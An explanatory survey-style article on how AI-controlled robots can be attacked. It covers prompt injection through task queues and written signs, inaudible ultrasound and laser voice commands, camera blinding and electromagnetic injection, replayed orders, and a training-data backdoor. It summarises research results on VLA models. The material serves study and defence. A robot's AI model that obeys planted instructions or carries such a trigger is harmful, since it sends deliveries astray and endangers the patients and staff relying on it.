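# Sensor attacks and digital prompt injection against AI-controlled robots

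## How does a robot turn signals and words into movement?

An embodied agent is an AI system that controls a physical body such as a robot arm, a drone or a vehicle. For decades, most robots ran programs that engineers wrote for a fixed set of tasks. Many newer ones run on large neural networks trained on text, images and recordings of robots at work, so people can give them orders in ordinary language.

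These networks also give an attacker more ways in. A sensor-level attack works through what the robot's sensors pick up, such as light, sound, printed patterns or replayed signals. Prompt injection is text from an unauthorised source that a model treats as an instruction. It can arrive in a document or a job list, without the attacker being near the robot. A written sign in the robot's path can combine the two, because the attacker's text reaches the model through the robot's sensors. Most of the research is recent. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey from Wuhan University (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), counted one published attack from 2022, one from 2023 and thirty from the first seven and a half months of 2026.

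Suppose a hospital delivery robot carries medicines and samples between the wards, the pharmacy and a laboratory in a separate building. It has a camera, a microphone and a laser rangefinder (LiDAR), which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Outdoors, it works out its position from satellite signals. It also connects to a task queue, an online list where hospital staff and software enter delivery jobs.

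### One command, step by step

A nurse loads a tray and says, "Take these samples to the laboratory." The microphone turns the sound into a varying voltage, which a circuit amplifies, filters and digitises. Speech-recognition software converts the resulting numbers into text. The model receives this text without the audio, so its input doesn't show who spoke unless another component adds that information.

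The camera does much the same with light. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a light-sensitive chip produces electrical signals, circuits clean up and digitise them, and an image processor corrects the picture. Some cameras also contain a motion sensor for image stabilisation, which can change the image even though it doesn't measure light. None of these conversions checks where the light or sound came from, so a ceiling lamp and an attacker's laser can produce the same bright pixel.

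Next, software converts the data into a form the model can process. A neural network called an image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Other software splits the nurse's sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token gets an embedding too. The model processes all the embeddings together. Robot models usually have a separate image encoder, but NEO-VLA, a model from Nanyang Technological University, SenseTime Research and Ropedia, passes pixels almost directly into its main network, as DoNews reported in *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026).

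The model then produces a plan or a movement. A controller, which is conventional software, converts that into wheel speeds, and the motors turn. As the robot moves down the corridor, its camera view changes and the cycle begins again.

Liu and colleagues write this cycle as a chain:

(u, m, o) → s → h → p → a → r → x

| Symbol | Meaning | In the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| u | the user's task | "Take these samples to the laboratory" |
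| m | context: history, stored memory, retrieved information | the job's entry in the task queue, notes from earlier trips |
| o | observation: raw data from the sensors | camera pixels, LiDAR distances, satellite signals |
| s | world state: a structured description of the surroundings | a map with the robot's position and a closed door ahead |
| h | the model's internal reasoning | numbers inside the network, sometimes written notes as well |
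| p | the plan | go to the lift, leave by the east door, cross the yard |
| a | an action in a form the machine can execute | drive forward two metres |
| r | the robot's own state after the action | wheel positions, speed |
| x | the state of the physical surroundings afterwards | the robot at the lift, the tray still on board |

The chain forms a loop, because x determines the next o. In the full version, each symbol except u has a time step, so the observation at one moment leads to the surroundings at the next.

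As the notation shows, an error in one step can carry into the next. If the position in s is wrong, p can be a flawless plan that starts from the wrong place. Errors can also grow, because a wrong movement changes the next observation, which then feeds the next decision. A robot that misreads one picture may spend the next minute acting on the consequences, whereas a chatbot that makes the same mistake gives one bad answer.

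The notation separates the robot's inputs more neatly than the robot itself does. The nurse's order counts as u, but it reached the robot as sound, through the same microphone that picks up everyone else in the corridor.

### Plans in words, and movements without them

Robot designers use large models in two main ways, and they differ in how much of the chain a person can inspect.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. When used as a planner, it writes out the steps of a task and leaves the movement to a conventional controller. SayCan, an early system of this kind, used a language model to choose the steps. A current example, *MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), connects a general-purpose VLM to a robot arm without training the model for the tasks. The model first breaks the instruction into subgoals, each with a test for completion. It then proposes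 short batches of commands such as "move forward by 12.20mm". The controller checks each command, converts it into motion, and records what the arm actually did. The model receives these measurements and new images before it proposes the next batch. A separate monitoring process can cancel pending commands if, for example, the arm has picked up the wrong object.

The system's task success rate (the share of trials in which a robot completes its legitimate task) was 66.7% on a standard set of simulated tasks and averaged 95% on a real arm. With a stronger vision-language model, the simulated success rate rose to 83.3%.

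In this design p and a exist as text, so software or a person can check the plan against the nurse's order before anything moves. Liu and colleagues make the same point about hierarchical robots in general, and add that this check helps only if somebody uses it. If the controller accepts whatever the planner writes, every upstream error passes through to the controller.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe the usual three parts: an image encoder, a language model at the centre, and an action decoder that converts the language model's output into motion. In the notation above, a VLA is a probability distribution

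π(a | o, u)

which gives the probability of each possible action a, given the observations so far and the instruction. Developers usually train it to imitate human demonstrations. RT-2, the model that made the approach prominent, treated movements as if they were words: it divided each motion into numbered steps and produced those numbers as tokens, just as a language model produces text. Later models generate continuous movements instead. The output for an arm might be a shift of a few centimetres, a rotation of a few degrees, and "gripper closed".

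People may not be able to read anything between o and a in such a model. The quantities s, h and p may exist only as patterns of numbers inside the network, or may not exist separately at all. Someone who wants to know why the hospital robot turned left may therefore have only the camera image, the instruction and the turn itself to examine.

Many VLAs produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements, from a single observation. This makes motion smoother, but the robot may carry out the later movements based on an image that is already out of date. VLM planners can also fall behind because they take time to answer each question. In the MotorMind tests, Li and colleagues measured an average of 0.276 seconds per question for the fastest model and 8.724 seconds for the most accurate, GPT-6 Astra. The most accurate model may therefore be the one that processes new images least often.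 A delivery robot moving at one metre per second would cover about 28 centimetres in the shorter time and nearly nine metres in the longer.

The distinction between the designs has become less sharp. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system that combines a VLM, which plans and tracks progress, with a VLA, which moves the robot. When asked to pack a suitcase for London, the VLM can look up the traveller's itinerary and a weather forecast, then instruct the VLA to pack the rain jacket. The VLA can also write short plain-language notes before it acts, as detailed as "move the gripper to the left", so not every VLA's plan is hidden. The suitcase example also shows that a physical movement can depend on a lot of ordinary software, since a web page about the weather helps determine what the arm picks up.

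### Why text can act as a command

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In direct prompt injection, the attacker addresses the model through the user's channel, as a visitor might by speaking to the hospital robot. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts text into material that the model will process while doing someone else's task, such as the notes field of a delivery job. Text in a file and text on a wall sign are classified as different attacks, but both exploit the same weakness in the model.

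Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Two months later, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) showed that simple handwritten inputs could divert GPT-3, then OpenAI's widely used language model, from its assigned goal or make it reveal its hidden instructions. In 2023, security researchers named the indirect form, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that applications are likely to retrieve, and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat.

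Prompt injection works because a language model takes in instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, which it uses to calculate the likely next token. Developers build that sequence by joining their own rules, the user's request and any documents the task calls for. In the hospital robot, the rule that it must never leave the grounds and the note on a delivery job are next to each other in the same sequence.

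Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for ordinary data, and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models offer no equivalent, because they only predict the next token and have no internal distinction between data and instructions. The flaw may therefore never have a complete fix.

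An ordinary language model doesn't distinguish instructions from data at its first layer. The word "stop" has the same embedding in an order from the hospital as in a delivery note, so the model has to infer from context which it is reading. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tried to build in the distinction by applying a fixed rotation to the embedding of every token that came in as data. The average share of successful attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test of indirect injection and from 45% to 36% on another, so many attacks still succeeded. The comparison models already had special markers around the data, so the improvement was in addition to any benefit from those markers.

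Markers alone do poorly. Commercial models use role tags to label each stretch of text as coming from the developer, the user or an outside tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers on language models' internal activity to measure which role a model assigned to a piece of text. The assigned role followed the text's style far more than its tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make a software agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

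These experiments used text, with no robot involved. There is still good reason to think the weakness carries over to robots, since the middle of a VLA is a language model, and Li and colleagues list prompt injection among the vulnerabilities it brings. Training on robot movements can remove the language ability, and the weakness with it, but developers who want a capable robot will want to keep that ability. When NEO-VLA's developers trained on robot data alone, the model lost its ability to understand and produce text, and it completed only 10.7% of tasks in altered simulated scenes. With mixed training, it kept that ability and completed 69.4%, according to DoNews.

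### Describing an attacker and counting successes

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can do. Without one, a claim that a robot is "vulnerable" means very little. In Lu and colleagues' tests of VLA-controlled arms, the attacker wants the robot to fail its task or perform a wrong action. The attacker can send physical signals into the camera or microphone but cannot alter digital data, and does not know the model's design, its training data or which type of sensor the robot uses.

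That last condition is a strict form of black-box access, in which an attacker can at most supply inputs and observe the outputs. With white-box access, the attacker also knows the model's internal parameters and can calculate the most damaging change to an input. An attacker with access between these two may know the robot's general design and the list of skills it can call on, but not the parameters. For robots, physical distance also matters. A visitor in the corridor can reach the hospital robot's microphone, while a person who can write to the task queue might be in another country.

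Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's stated goal is reached. The rate depends heavily on where they measure it. Suppose the hospital robot's planner writes the attacker's destination into its plan in 60 of 100 trials. The controller rejects 30 of those plans because the route is blocked or off limits, and the robot reaches the wrong building in 20 trials. The attack success rate is 60% measured at the planner, 30% at the controller and 20% at the destination. Liu and colleagues warn that studies which count an attack as successful whenever the model fails to refuse will systematically overstate the physical danger, because the robot may lack the skill, reach or clear path to carry out the instructions. The percentages from Zverev and colleagues count written outputs, not robot movements.

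MotorMind failed a third of its simulated tasks without any attack, so a failed delivery during an attack is weak evidence that the attack caused the failure. Studies therefore need to report the task success rate without an attacker alongside the attack success rate, and to define the attacker's goal specifically enough that the robot would rarely achieve it by mistake.

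## What separates a sensor attack from a prompt injection?

An attack such as a written sign can be both a sensor attack and a prompt injection, because the first term describes how the attack reaches the robot and the second describes what it does to the model. To put each attack in a single category, researchers have to choose which description takes priority, and they have chosen differently.

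### The first broken boundary

A trust boundary is a point where information crosses into a part of the system that will rely on it. Liu and colleagues classify each attack by the first such boundary that the attacker breaks. More exactly, they look for the earliest point at which the attacker can act directly on something the system uses, such as an image, a map or a plan, and make it untrustworthy. They record the method and the consequences separately, and write an attack as

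A = ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩

Here B₀ is the first boundary broken, M is the method, P is the path of boundaries the damage then crosses, and E is the final effect. Suppose someone plants an instruction in the notes field of a hospital robot's delivery job, causing the robot to take blood samples to the wrong building. B₀ is the robot's context, M is prompt injection, P runs through the plan and the movement commands, and E is the misdelivery.

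Classifying attacks by method alone wouldn't show where they start, since a prompt injection can come from the user, a screen on the wall, a stored document or another robot. Classifying them by outcome would be even less useful, because most successful attacks end with the robot doing something wrong and nearly all of them would fall into the same category.

Liu and colleagues list twelve places where an attack can start. The five that matter most here correspond to the inputs and world state in the chain from the previous section. The user's channel is u, and context and memory are m. The observation o includes two entry points, the meaning of things in the scene (signs, labels, screens) and the raw sensor data. The world state s is a separate entry point because an attacker can falsify the position or map that software calculates from sensor data without touching the sensors. The robot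 may then follow the nurse's order faithfully but plan the wrong route.

The important difference among attacks that arrive through the observation o is what fails first. If an attacker puts real text in the scene, and the camera and text-recognition software read it correctly, the first failure is one of authority, because the robot treats part of its surroundings as an order. If the attacker alters the light, sound or pixels so that the observation itself is wrong, the first failure is in perception. A sharper camera might help with some corrupted images, but it would not stop the robot from obeying a sign.

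It is fairly easy to check whether a robot has read a sign correctly. It is harder to check whether the robot was wrong to obey it, because a robot should obey some signs, such as a notice that the lift is out of order. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with three driving scenes in which a sign gives the same instruction to turn right. In the first, the sign steers the car around a roadblock. In the second, it belongs to a car park and is irrelevant to the journey. In the third, an attacker has placed it to send the car off a cliff. The pixels carry no provenance (a record of which source a piece of information came from), so the model has no direct way to tell the signs apart from the camera image. Neither obeying every sign nor ignoring every sign would keep the car safe. The paper therefore defines a sign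 as misleading if following it breaks a safety constraint or departs from what the user wanted, which can depend on facts that don't appear on the sign.

### Two questions for the hard cases

An adversarial patch, a visible pattern computed to make a model err, is hard to classify under the rule. Liu and colleagues group patches with corrupted sensor data because, in their view, the attacker distorts the raw image first. That is true of a digital patch, which changes the pixels after the camera has produced them. But if the patch is printed on paper and stuck to a door, the camera photographs it accurately. The damage begins one step later, when the image encoder turns the accurate picture into misleading numbers.

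An inaudible voice command can be classified either way. The attacker sends sound that people can't hear, and the microphone's own electronics turn it into a signal that resembles speech. The signal is forged, but it works only because software converts it into words for the model. Liu and colleagues list audio under sensors and speech commands under the user's channel. In their checklist for overlapping cases, the first "yes" decides the category, and the question about the user's channel comes before the one about raw signals. If the hospital robot takes spoken orders, the inaudible command therefore falls under user instructions. Their definition suggests a sensor attack instead, because the microphone's output was false before any software treated it as an order.

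Two questions sort these cases more easily:

1. Is the sensor reading faithful? It is if the sensor's output matches what a properly working sensor of that type should report about the scene.
2. Does the effect depend on what the words mean? One way to tell is to imagine rewording them. If a different sentence with the same meaning would have the same effect, and a scrambled sentence would not, the meaning matters.

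This table groups attacks on the hospital robot by the answers to these questions. The first question doesn't apply to the bottom row, because those attacks don't pass through a sensor.

| | Effect depends on what the words mean | Effect does not depend on what words mean |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful sensor reading** | A sign by the lift gives another destination; a loudspeaker replays a nurse's old order | A printed patch on a door makes the model misidentify it |
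| **False sensor reading** | The microphone turns an inaudible command into speech | A strong light blinds the camera |
| **No sensor involved** | A document attached to a delivery job contains an instruction | A forged software message reports obstacles that aren't there |

The attacks in the top two rows are sensor-level attacks, and those in the left-hand column are prompt injections. The sign, the replayed order and the inaudible command are therefore both. The document is only a prompt injection, while the patch and the blinding light are only sensor-level attacks.

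The replayed order is the hardest case to classify. The microphone accurately recorded the sound in the corridor, and the words were a legitimate order when the nurse first spoke them. The robot is mistaken about who is speaking and when, which neither question covers. Replayed satellite signals are hard to classify for a different reason. The receiver picks up real radio waves but calculates a position where the robot isn't, so the answer to the first question depends on whether "reading" means the radio signal or the position.

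Whether bright light makes a camera's picture false is a matter of degree. A camera accurately shows a corridor lit by a bright lamp until the light overwhelms the sensor. A false reading also doesn't prove that there was an attacker. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms* that an attacker's laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure in a LiDAR.

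Some attacks have features of both columns. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes CHAI, an attack that uses misleading signs. The attacker optimises both the message and the appearance of the lettering, and the effect depends on both. The paper also summarises work by Jones and colleagues in which text added to a VLA's instructions could produce chaotic movement even when the text made no sense. That attack arrives as text but belongs in the right-hand column, because the model isn't following any instruction that a reader could find in it.

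*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) describes an attack that uses a forged obstacle message. The attacker has access to the robot's middleware, the software that carries messages between its components, and uses it to publish false LiDAR distances. Another component converts these distances into a short description of the surroundings and places it in the language model's prompt. The attack involves no laser and no text written by the attacker. Dorzhiev still counts it as prompt injection in a broad sense, which covers any manipulated input that ends up in the prompt, but also gives it the narrower name "context poisoning".

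That classification is based on where the input ends up, while Liu and colleagues classify attacks by where the input enters. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) also defines prompt injection broadly, with routes that include typed text, text read by a camera, transcribed speech, web pages, the robot's memory and other agents. This grouping makes sense for someone studying the model, because the model processes all of these inputs in the same computation. It is less useful to the hospital, which has to guard each route separately, since restricting who can edit the task queue doesn't protect the robot from posters in the corridor.

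The point of entry also affects where investigators find evidence of an attack. Suppose the samples turn up in the wrong building, and the hospital has kept a log of every stage. If a sign caused the error, the stored images show readable text that the robot should not have followed. A patch leaves an accurate picture of a strange pattern, and a blinding light leaves frames in which the corridor isn't visible. An inaudible command leaves an order in the audio file that nobody in the corridor heard. A replayed order may match an earlier recording. If the instruction came in a document, the camera and microphone logs show an ordinary trip, and the investigator has to look in the task queue.

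### Other ways to divide the field

In their April 2026 survey of VLA safety, Li and colleagues classify attacks by when they occur. Training-time attacks tamper with the data or the model before anyone uses the robot, and inference-time attacks happen while the robot is working. The survey divides inference-time attacks into semantic jailbreaks (language that gets past a model's safety training), visual perturbations and physical interventions. This scheme is useful because it pairs each threat with the stage at which developers can address it.

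The timing of an attack doesn't always place it in a single category, though. In State Backdoor, the attacker poisons the training data so that a particular starting position of the robot's joints later triggers bad behaviour. Li and colleagues list this attack under both training and inference. Under the first-boundary rule, its primary category is the supply chain, because that is where the attacker planted the behaviour. The later trigger is a separate entry in the record.

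Ma and colleagues, writing in February 2026, argue that many failures come from a mismatch between language models and cyber-physical systems (machines in which software controls physical processes), rather than from either alone. A robot may understand an order to grasp a fragile glass quickly and make a sensible plan, yet accelerate so hard that the glass slips. Language describes the task but leaves out the friction and forces that determine whether it is safe. They add that the same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another, and that a series of individually safe steps can end in an unsafe result.

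The first-boundary rule doesn't apply to the case of the glass, because there is no attacker. Ma and colleagues explain why a mistake becomes an accident, and Liu and colleagues explain how an attacker gets in, so the two accounts are mostly compatible. The February survey is less tidy, however, as a scheme for sorting attacks. It puts CHAI's signs among attacks on the consistency between vision and language, but another attack that uses text in the surroundings among physical and environmental threats. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a review of more than 500 papers, object that the February survey doesn't classify attacks and defences component by component. Their review is arranged by capability, from perception to systems with memory and tools, and discusses sensor spoofing and jamming under each sense.

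*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers, assigns each study to the layer of the system where the risk is mainly introduced, whatever its final consequence. Liu and colleagues use almost the same principle, but *SoK* classifies signs differently. Its definition of prompt injection includes text that the robot perceives in the scene, yet it files the sign attack CHAI under visual manipulation, next to patches.

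| Survey | Misleading sign | Printed patch | Signal sent into a sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Physical semantic environment | Perception and sensors | Perception and sensors |
| Li and colleagues | Visual perturbation | Visual perturbation | Physical intervention |
| Ma and colleagues | Cross-modal attack or environmental threat | Cross-modal attack or environmental threat | Sensor integrity attack |
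| Gong and colleagues | Visual manipulation | Visual manipulation | Signal manipulation |

All four surveys separate the sign from the injected signal, but they disagree about the patch, which only Liu and colleagues group with the signal. The two questions explain why. The camera reports a patch faithfully, as it does a sign, but like a blinding light, the patch doesn't rely on the meaning of words. A hospital deciding whether to buy better cameras should group the patch with the sign, since more accurate pictures won't stop either. It should group the patch with the light when deciding how to limit what text can command, since those limits won't stop either. Feng and colleagues say their own four-layer scheme isn't universally superior to the alternatives, and the same is true of the other surveys' schemes.

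### Where the research has gone

Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks published up to 15 August 2026. Half of them, 29, involve perception and sensors, 15 involve user instructions, and 10 involve the meaning of things in the scene. Only two involve memory and retrieved context, which includes documents and tool results. A record can appear in several categories, so the numbers don't add up to 58.

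These totals count every surface that the coders assigned to an attack, including those it reaches later, so they don't follow the first-boundary rule. Eight of the ten scene-meaning records are also among the 29 sensor records, as expected, since a sign has to pass through the camera. Six of the 29 also carry the code for tampering before deployment. Excluding records that are also coded for the supply chain, user instructions or scene meaning leaves 14, most of which concern patches, textures or altered images. Only one of the 29, the study by Lu and colleagues, has the label "physical sensor-signal injection". The large total for sensors is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly researchers have tested lasers, ultrasound or other injected signals against these robots.

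The counts also don't measure risk. Liu and colleagues attribute the concentration partly to the popularity of VLA research and partly to how easily researchers can build numerical tests for images and movements. The collection leaves out most conventional robot security, including much of the older work that Ma and colleagues review, such as work on counterfeit satellite signals and sound waves that disturb a drone's motion sensors. It also leaves out prompt injection against software agents that have no body, although a robot that reads documents may share their weakness.

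To estimate risk, a hospital would need to know how often attackers try each method, how often they succeed on robots like its own, and how much harm follows. The number of papers doesn't measure any of these. If the hospital's robots take every job from an online queue, the category with two records may matter most.

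## What can injected or replayed signals make a robot do?

Injected signals can blind a robot's camera, blur or put stripes across its images, drown out an instruction, or add a false one. Replayed signals can repeat an old order or give a vehicle the wrong position. Researchers first demonstrated most of these effects on phones, smart speakers and cars. The main evidence about VLA-controlled robots comes from *Phantom Menace*, in which Lu and colleagues tested eight attacks on four models.

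### Why sensors accept false signals

Engineers design a sensor to measure one thing, but its parts often respond to other things as well, and they respond accurately only within limits.

The simplest sensor limit is saturation. Each pixel in a camera collects electric charge in proportion to the light that falls on it. Once the pixel is full, that part of the picture stays at full brightness whatever is in front of the camera. Microphones have a similar limit. Intense ultrasound, which people nearby can't hear, can overload a microphone or its amplifier so that speech no longer registers.

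Most consumer cameras also capture a picture one row at a time, a design called a rolling shutter. If a light flickers quickly enough, some rows record it when it is bright and others when it is dim. In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles (2021) used rapidly flickering light to put coloured stripes across objects in a camera's pictures. People see steady light because their eyes average out the flicker.

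The wiring behind the camera is another weak point because any wire can act as an aerial. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, explain that electromagnetic energy can alter pixel values on their way to the processor or make whole rows disappear. Each pixel measures only red, green or blue, and software estimates the missing colours from neighbouring pixels. When a row goes missing, the colour pattern no longer lines up and bands of false colour appear. An attacker doesn't need a clear view of the camera, because radio waves pass through many barriers. But the range may be short, since the antenna in these tests was never more than 20 centimetres from the camera equipment.

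Image stabilisation adds a second sensor that the camera has to trust. A motion sensor measures how the camera shakes, and the stabiliser shifts the picture the opposite way. If the true motion is v and the measured motion is m, the motion left in the picture is

v − m

A camera's stabiliser leaves a movement of v − m in the picture, where v is the camera's real motion and m is the motion its sensor measures. With an accurate sensor, this is zero. But the sensor contains a tiny moving mass, and sound at the right pitch makes the mass vibrate as if the camera were shaking. If the camera is still, v is zero, and the stabiliser adds a movement of −m to a picture that was already sharp.

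Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) showed in *Poltergeist* that the resulting blur can make object-detection software miss a car, report one on an empty stretch of road, or label a car as a bus. They tested four research detectors and the detector in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. In their first examples, they used image-editing software to add the blur to ordinary road photographs.

Microphones can turn ultrasound into speech because their output isn't exactly proportional to their input. A simple model is

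output = A·s + B·s²

where s is the incoming sound and A and B are constants. In a perfect microphone, B would be zero. In a real one it is not, and squaring a sound that contains two tones creates new tones, including one whose frequency is the difference between the original two. Two tones that are too high for people to hear can therefore produce one in the range of speech. The device has a filter to remove ultrasound, but the filter comes after the microphone, so the new tone passes through.

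*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used this effect to send silent commands to 16 products, including phones, a smart speaker and the navigation system of an Audi car. Each type of attack worked on at least one speech-recognition system. A separate study, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), reported success rates of 100% on an Android phone at three metres and 80% on an Amazon Echo at two metres.

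Microphones also respond to light. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) found that a laser whose brightness varies like a sound wave makes a microphone produce an electrical signal as if someone had spoken. This worked through closed windows, between buildings, and at 110 metres, the longest distance the researchers could safely test. The longest range they found reported in earlier ultrasound research was about 7.6 metres. The laser needs a clear line of sight to the microphone.

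Distance matters because many voice products treat anyone close enough to speak to them as a legitimate user. Sugawara and colleagues could unlock front doors and start cars linked to a user's account because the products either didn't check who was speaking or checked badly. A hospital that relies on locked doors to keep strangers away from its robot's microphone would also have to guard against laser light aimed through its windows.

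### Eight attacks on four models

None of those experiments involved a robot controlled by a large model. Lu and colleagues chose eight published attacks, six on cameras and two on microphones, and tested whether they would disrupt VLAs. An attacker can start and stop an injected signal at will, so unlike a printed patch, it may leave nothing at the scene to find.

Their method has three steps. First they collected the patterns that the attacks produce, recording some with real equipment and taking others from earlier papers. Then they added the patterns to the inputs of robots in LIBERO, a widely used simulator for robot arms. For the laser that blinds the camera, for example, the calculation is roughly

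attacked picture = original picture + w × recorded pattern

where a larger weight w means a stronger attack. Finally they used settings found in the simulator to attack a real arm.

The four models were OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0-fast. OpenVLA-OFT is a modified OpenVLA that combines several camera views with information about the robot's own position. LIBERO has four sets of tasks: Spatial varies where the objects are, Object varies which objects appear, Goal changes the instruction but keeps the scene the same, and Long requires more steps. The real robot, a Franka Panda arm with two cameras and a microphone, had to pick up a block and put it down. Each model had ten attempts under each condition.

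The table shows task success rates. The percentage in each cell is an average over the four simulated task sets, with the camera attacks at their strongest setting. The fraction is the result on the real arm.

| Attack | Effect on the input | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Normal picture and instruction | 77%, 5/10 | 97%, 8/10 | 94%, 10/10 | 86%, 10/10 |
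| Laser blinding | Glare hides the scene | 0%, 0/10 | 48%, 0/10 | 53%, 0/10 | 61%, 0/10 |
| Light projection | A false image overlaps the scene | 39%, 0/10 | 93%, 1/10 | 91%, 1/10 | 84%, 0/10 |
| Laser colour strips | Coloured bands cross the picture | 6%, 0/10 | 83%, 0/10 | 76%, 3/10 | 78%, 0/10 |
| Electromagnetic colour strips | Lost rows produce false colours | 46%, 0/10 | 96%, 0/10 | 93%, 6/10 | 84%, 0/10 |
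| Electromagnetic truncation | Parts of different frames join up | 2%, 0/10 | 66%, 0/10 | 76%, 0/10 | 76%, 0/10 |
| Ultrasound blur | The stabiliser smears the picture | 0%, 0/10 | 45%, 0/10 | 61%, 1/10 | 68%, 0/10 |
| Voice denial of service | Noise drowns out the instruction | 0%, 0/10 | 62%, 7/10 | 18%, 0/10 | 38%, 3/10 |
| Voice spoofing | A false command follows the real one | 47%, 3/10 | 2%, 0/10 | 78%, 9/10 | 86%, 9/10 |

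OpenVLA was the most fragile model in the simulator. Strong laser blinding reduced its success rate to 0% on all four task sets, and even the weakest ultrasound blur left it at 11% or less. The other models were less affected, mainly because they use several cameras, according to Lu and colleagues.

Success rates varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Under strong blur, OpenVLA-OFT completed 91% of the Spatial tasks but only 10% of the Long tasks and 9% of the Object tasks. Small errors that build up over a series of movements could explain the low score on the Long tasks, but length can't be the whole explanation, because the score on the Object tasks was just as low. Lu and colleagues distinguish between attacks that remove information about where and what the objects are, such as glare and blur, and attacks that add clutter but leave the objects recognisable, which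 did less damage in the simulator.

On the real arm, the attacks made the arm open its gripper and drop things, run into objects, grasp the wrong item, or move erratically. The success rates count both an arm that stops harmlessly and one that hits the table as failures, so they measure how well the attacks prevent the robot from doing its task but not how much harm they cause.

### Why did a false command stop one model and not another?

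In the voice-spoofing test, the attack added speech after the user's instruction, telling the robot not to move. OpenVLA-OFT completed 8 of 10 real tasks without the attack and none with it. π0 still completed 9 of 10 under attack.

Lu and colleagues argue that models which follow language better are easier to control with false commands. OpenVLA-OFT has an extra component that uses the instruction to adjust how the model processes the image. This helps it follow its user's instructions, and may also help it follow an attacker's. Lu and colleagues also say that OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT are more vulnerable because they have a language model at their core. This second explanation is weak, because the researchers describe all VLAs as having one.

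When the other microphone attack drowned out the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 7 of 10 real tasks, while π0 completed none. π0 therefore depended on receiving its instruction, even though a false command had almost no effect on it.

One explanation is that π0 uses an instruction mostly to recognise which familiar task to perform, so a few extra words at the end don't change which task it picks. Lu and colleagues suggest something similar, that the two π0 models may have memorised which actions go with which scenes and instructions. If they are right, π0 resisted the attack because it interpreted the added sentence poorly, not because it could identify the speaker. Developers who train later models to follow new instructions more closely could remove that protection without noticing.

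OpenVLA-OFT may have failed because the longer instruction confused it, rather than because it obeyed the command to stay still. The task success rate cannot distinguish between these explanations, but counting how often the arm actually stayed still would. The test also did not measure whether an attacker could make the arm perform a particular dangerous movement, which is harder than making it fail.

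A simpler explanation for OpenVLA-OFT's results without an instruction is that the scene in most LIBERO tasks suggests what to do, so the model can guess. In the Goal set, where every task has the same scene, its success rate without an instruction fell to 10%. A robot with only one job could probably keep working without its instruction, but the hospital robot couldn't, because the same corridor leads to the wards, the pharmacy and the laboratory.

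### Did the simulator predict the real arm?

Lu and colleagues say that the physical results align strongly with the simulation, and for the voice attacks they are right. In both, spoofing almost completely stopped OpenVLA-OFT and barely affected the π0 models. The simulation also predicted that OpenVLA-OFT would cope best without an instruction.

The camera results don't support the claim nearly as well. Under strong light projection, π0 had a success rate of 77% to 98% on the four simulated task sets, but succeeded only once in ten attempts on the real arm. The weaker settings don't explain the difference, because π0 succeeded at least 74.6% of the time in every simulated projection test. With strong electromagnetic colour strips, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded at least 90% of the time in simulation but failed every time on the real arm. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate,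 but chance is very unlikely to explain gaps this large.

Across all six camera attacks and all four models, the real arm completed 12 of 240 tasks, or 5%, compared with an average of 59% under the strong attacks in the simulator. Camera attacks did damage in both sets of tests, but the amount of damage and the ranking of the attacks differed. Light projection was among the mildest camera attacks in the simulator but almost as bad as laser blinding on the real arm. A developer who used the simulator to decide which attack to defend against first would probably have left projection until near the end.

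Several differences could explain the gap. The simulator adds a recorded pattern to a finished picture, but a real camera may change its exposure when extra light arrives, which alters the rest of the picture. Liu and colleagues list automatic exposure among the conditions that separate physical attacks from digital ones, along with viewing angle, distance, lighting and the robot's own motion. A real projector also lights the objects and the table, and the result looks different from each camera as the arm moves.

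The models themselves may have been less robust in the laboratory. Lu and colleagues adapted them to the real arm with one hour of recorded demonstrations, and OpenVLA failed half its attempts before any attack. The experiments don't separate this possible loss of robustness from the effects of the light. Either way, the camera attacks were more harmful on this arm than in the simulator, so a good score in simulation is weak evidence that a robot is safe. The same caution applies to retraining models on attacked images as a defence, because the paper reports only simulator results for it.

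### Genuine signals at the wrong time

A replay attack doesn't need false content. When a loudspeaker repeats a nurse's old order to a hospital robot, only the time and the source are wrong, so checking the content alone won't detect the attack.

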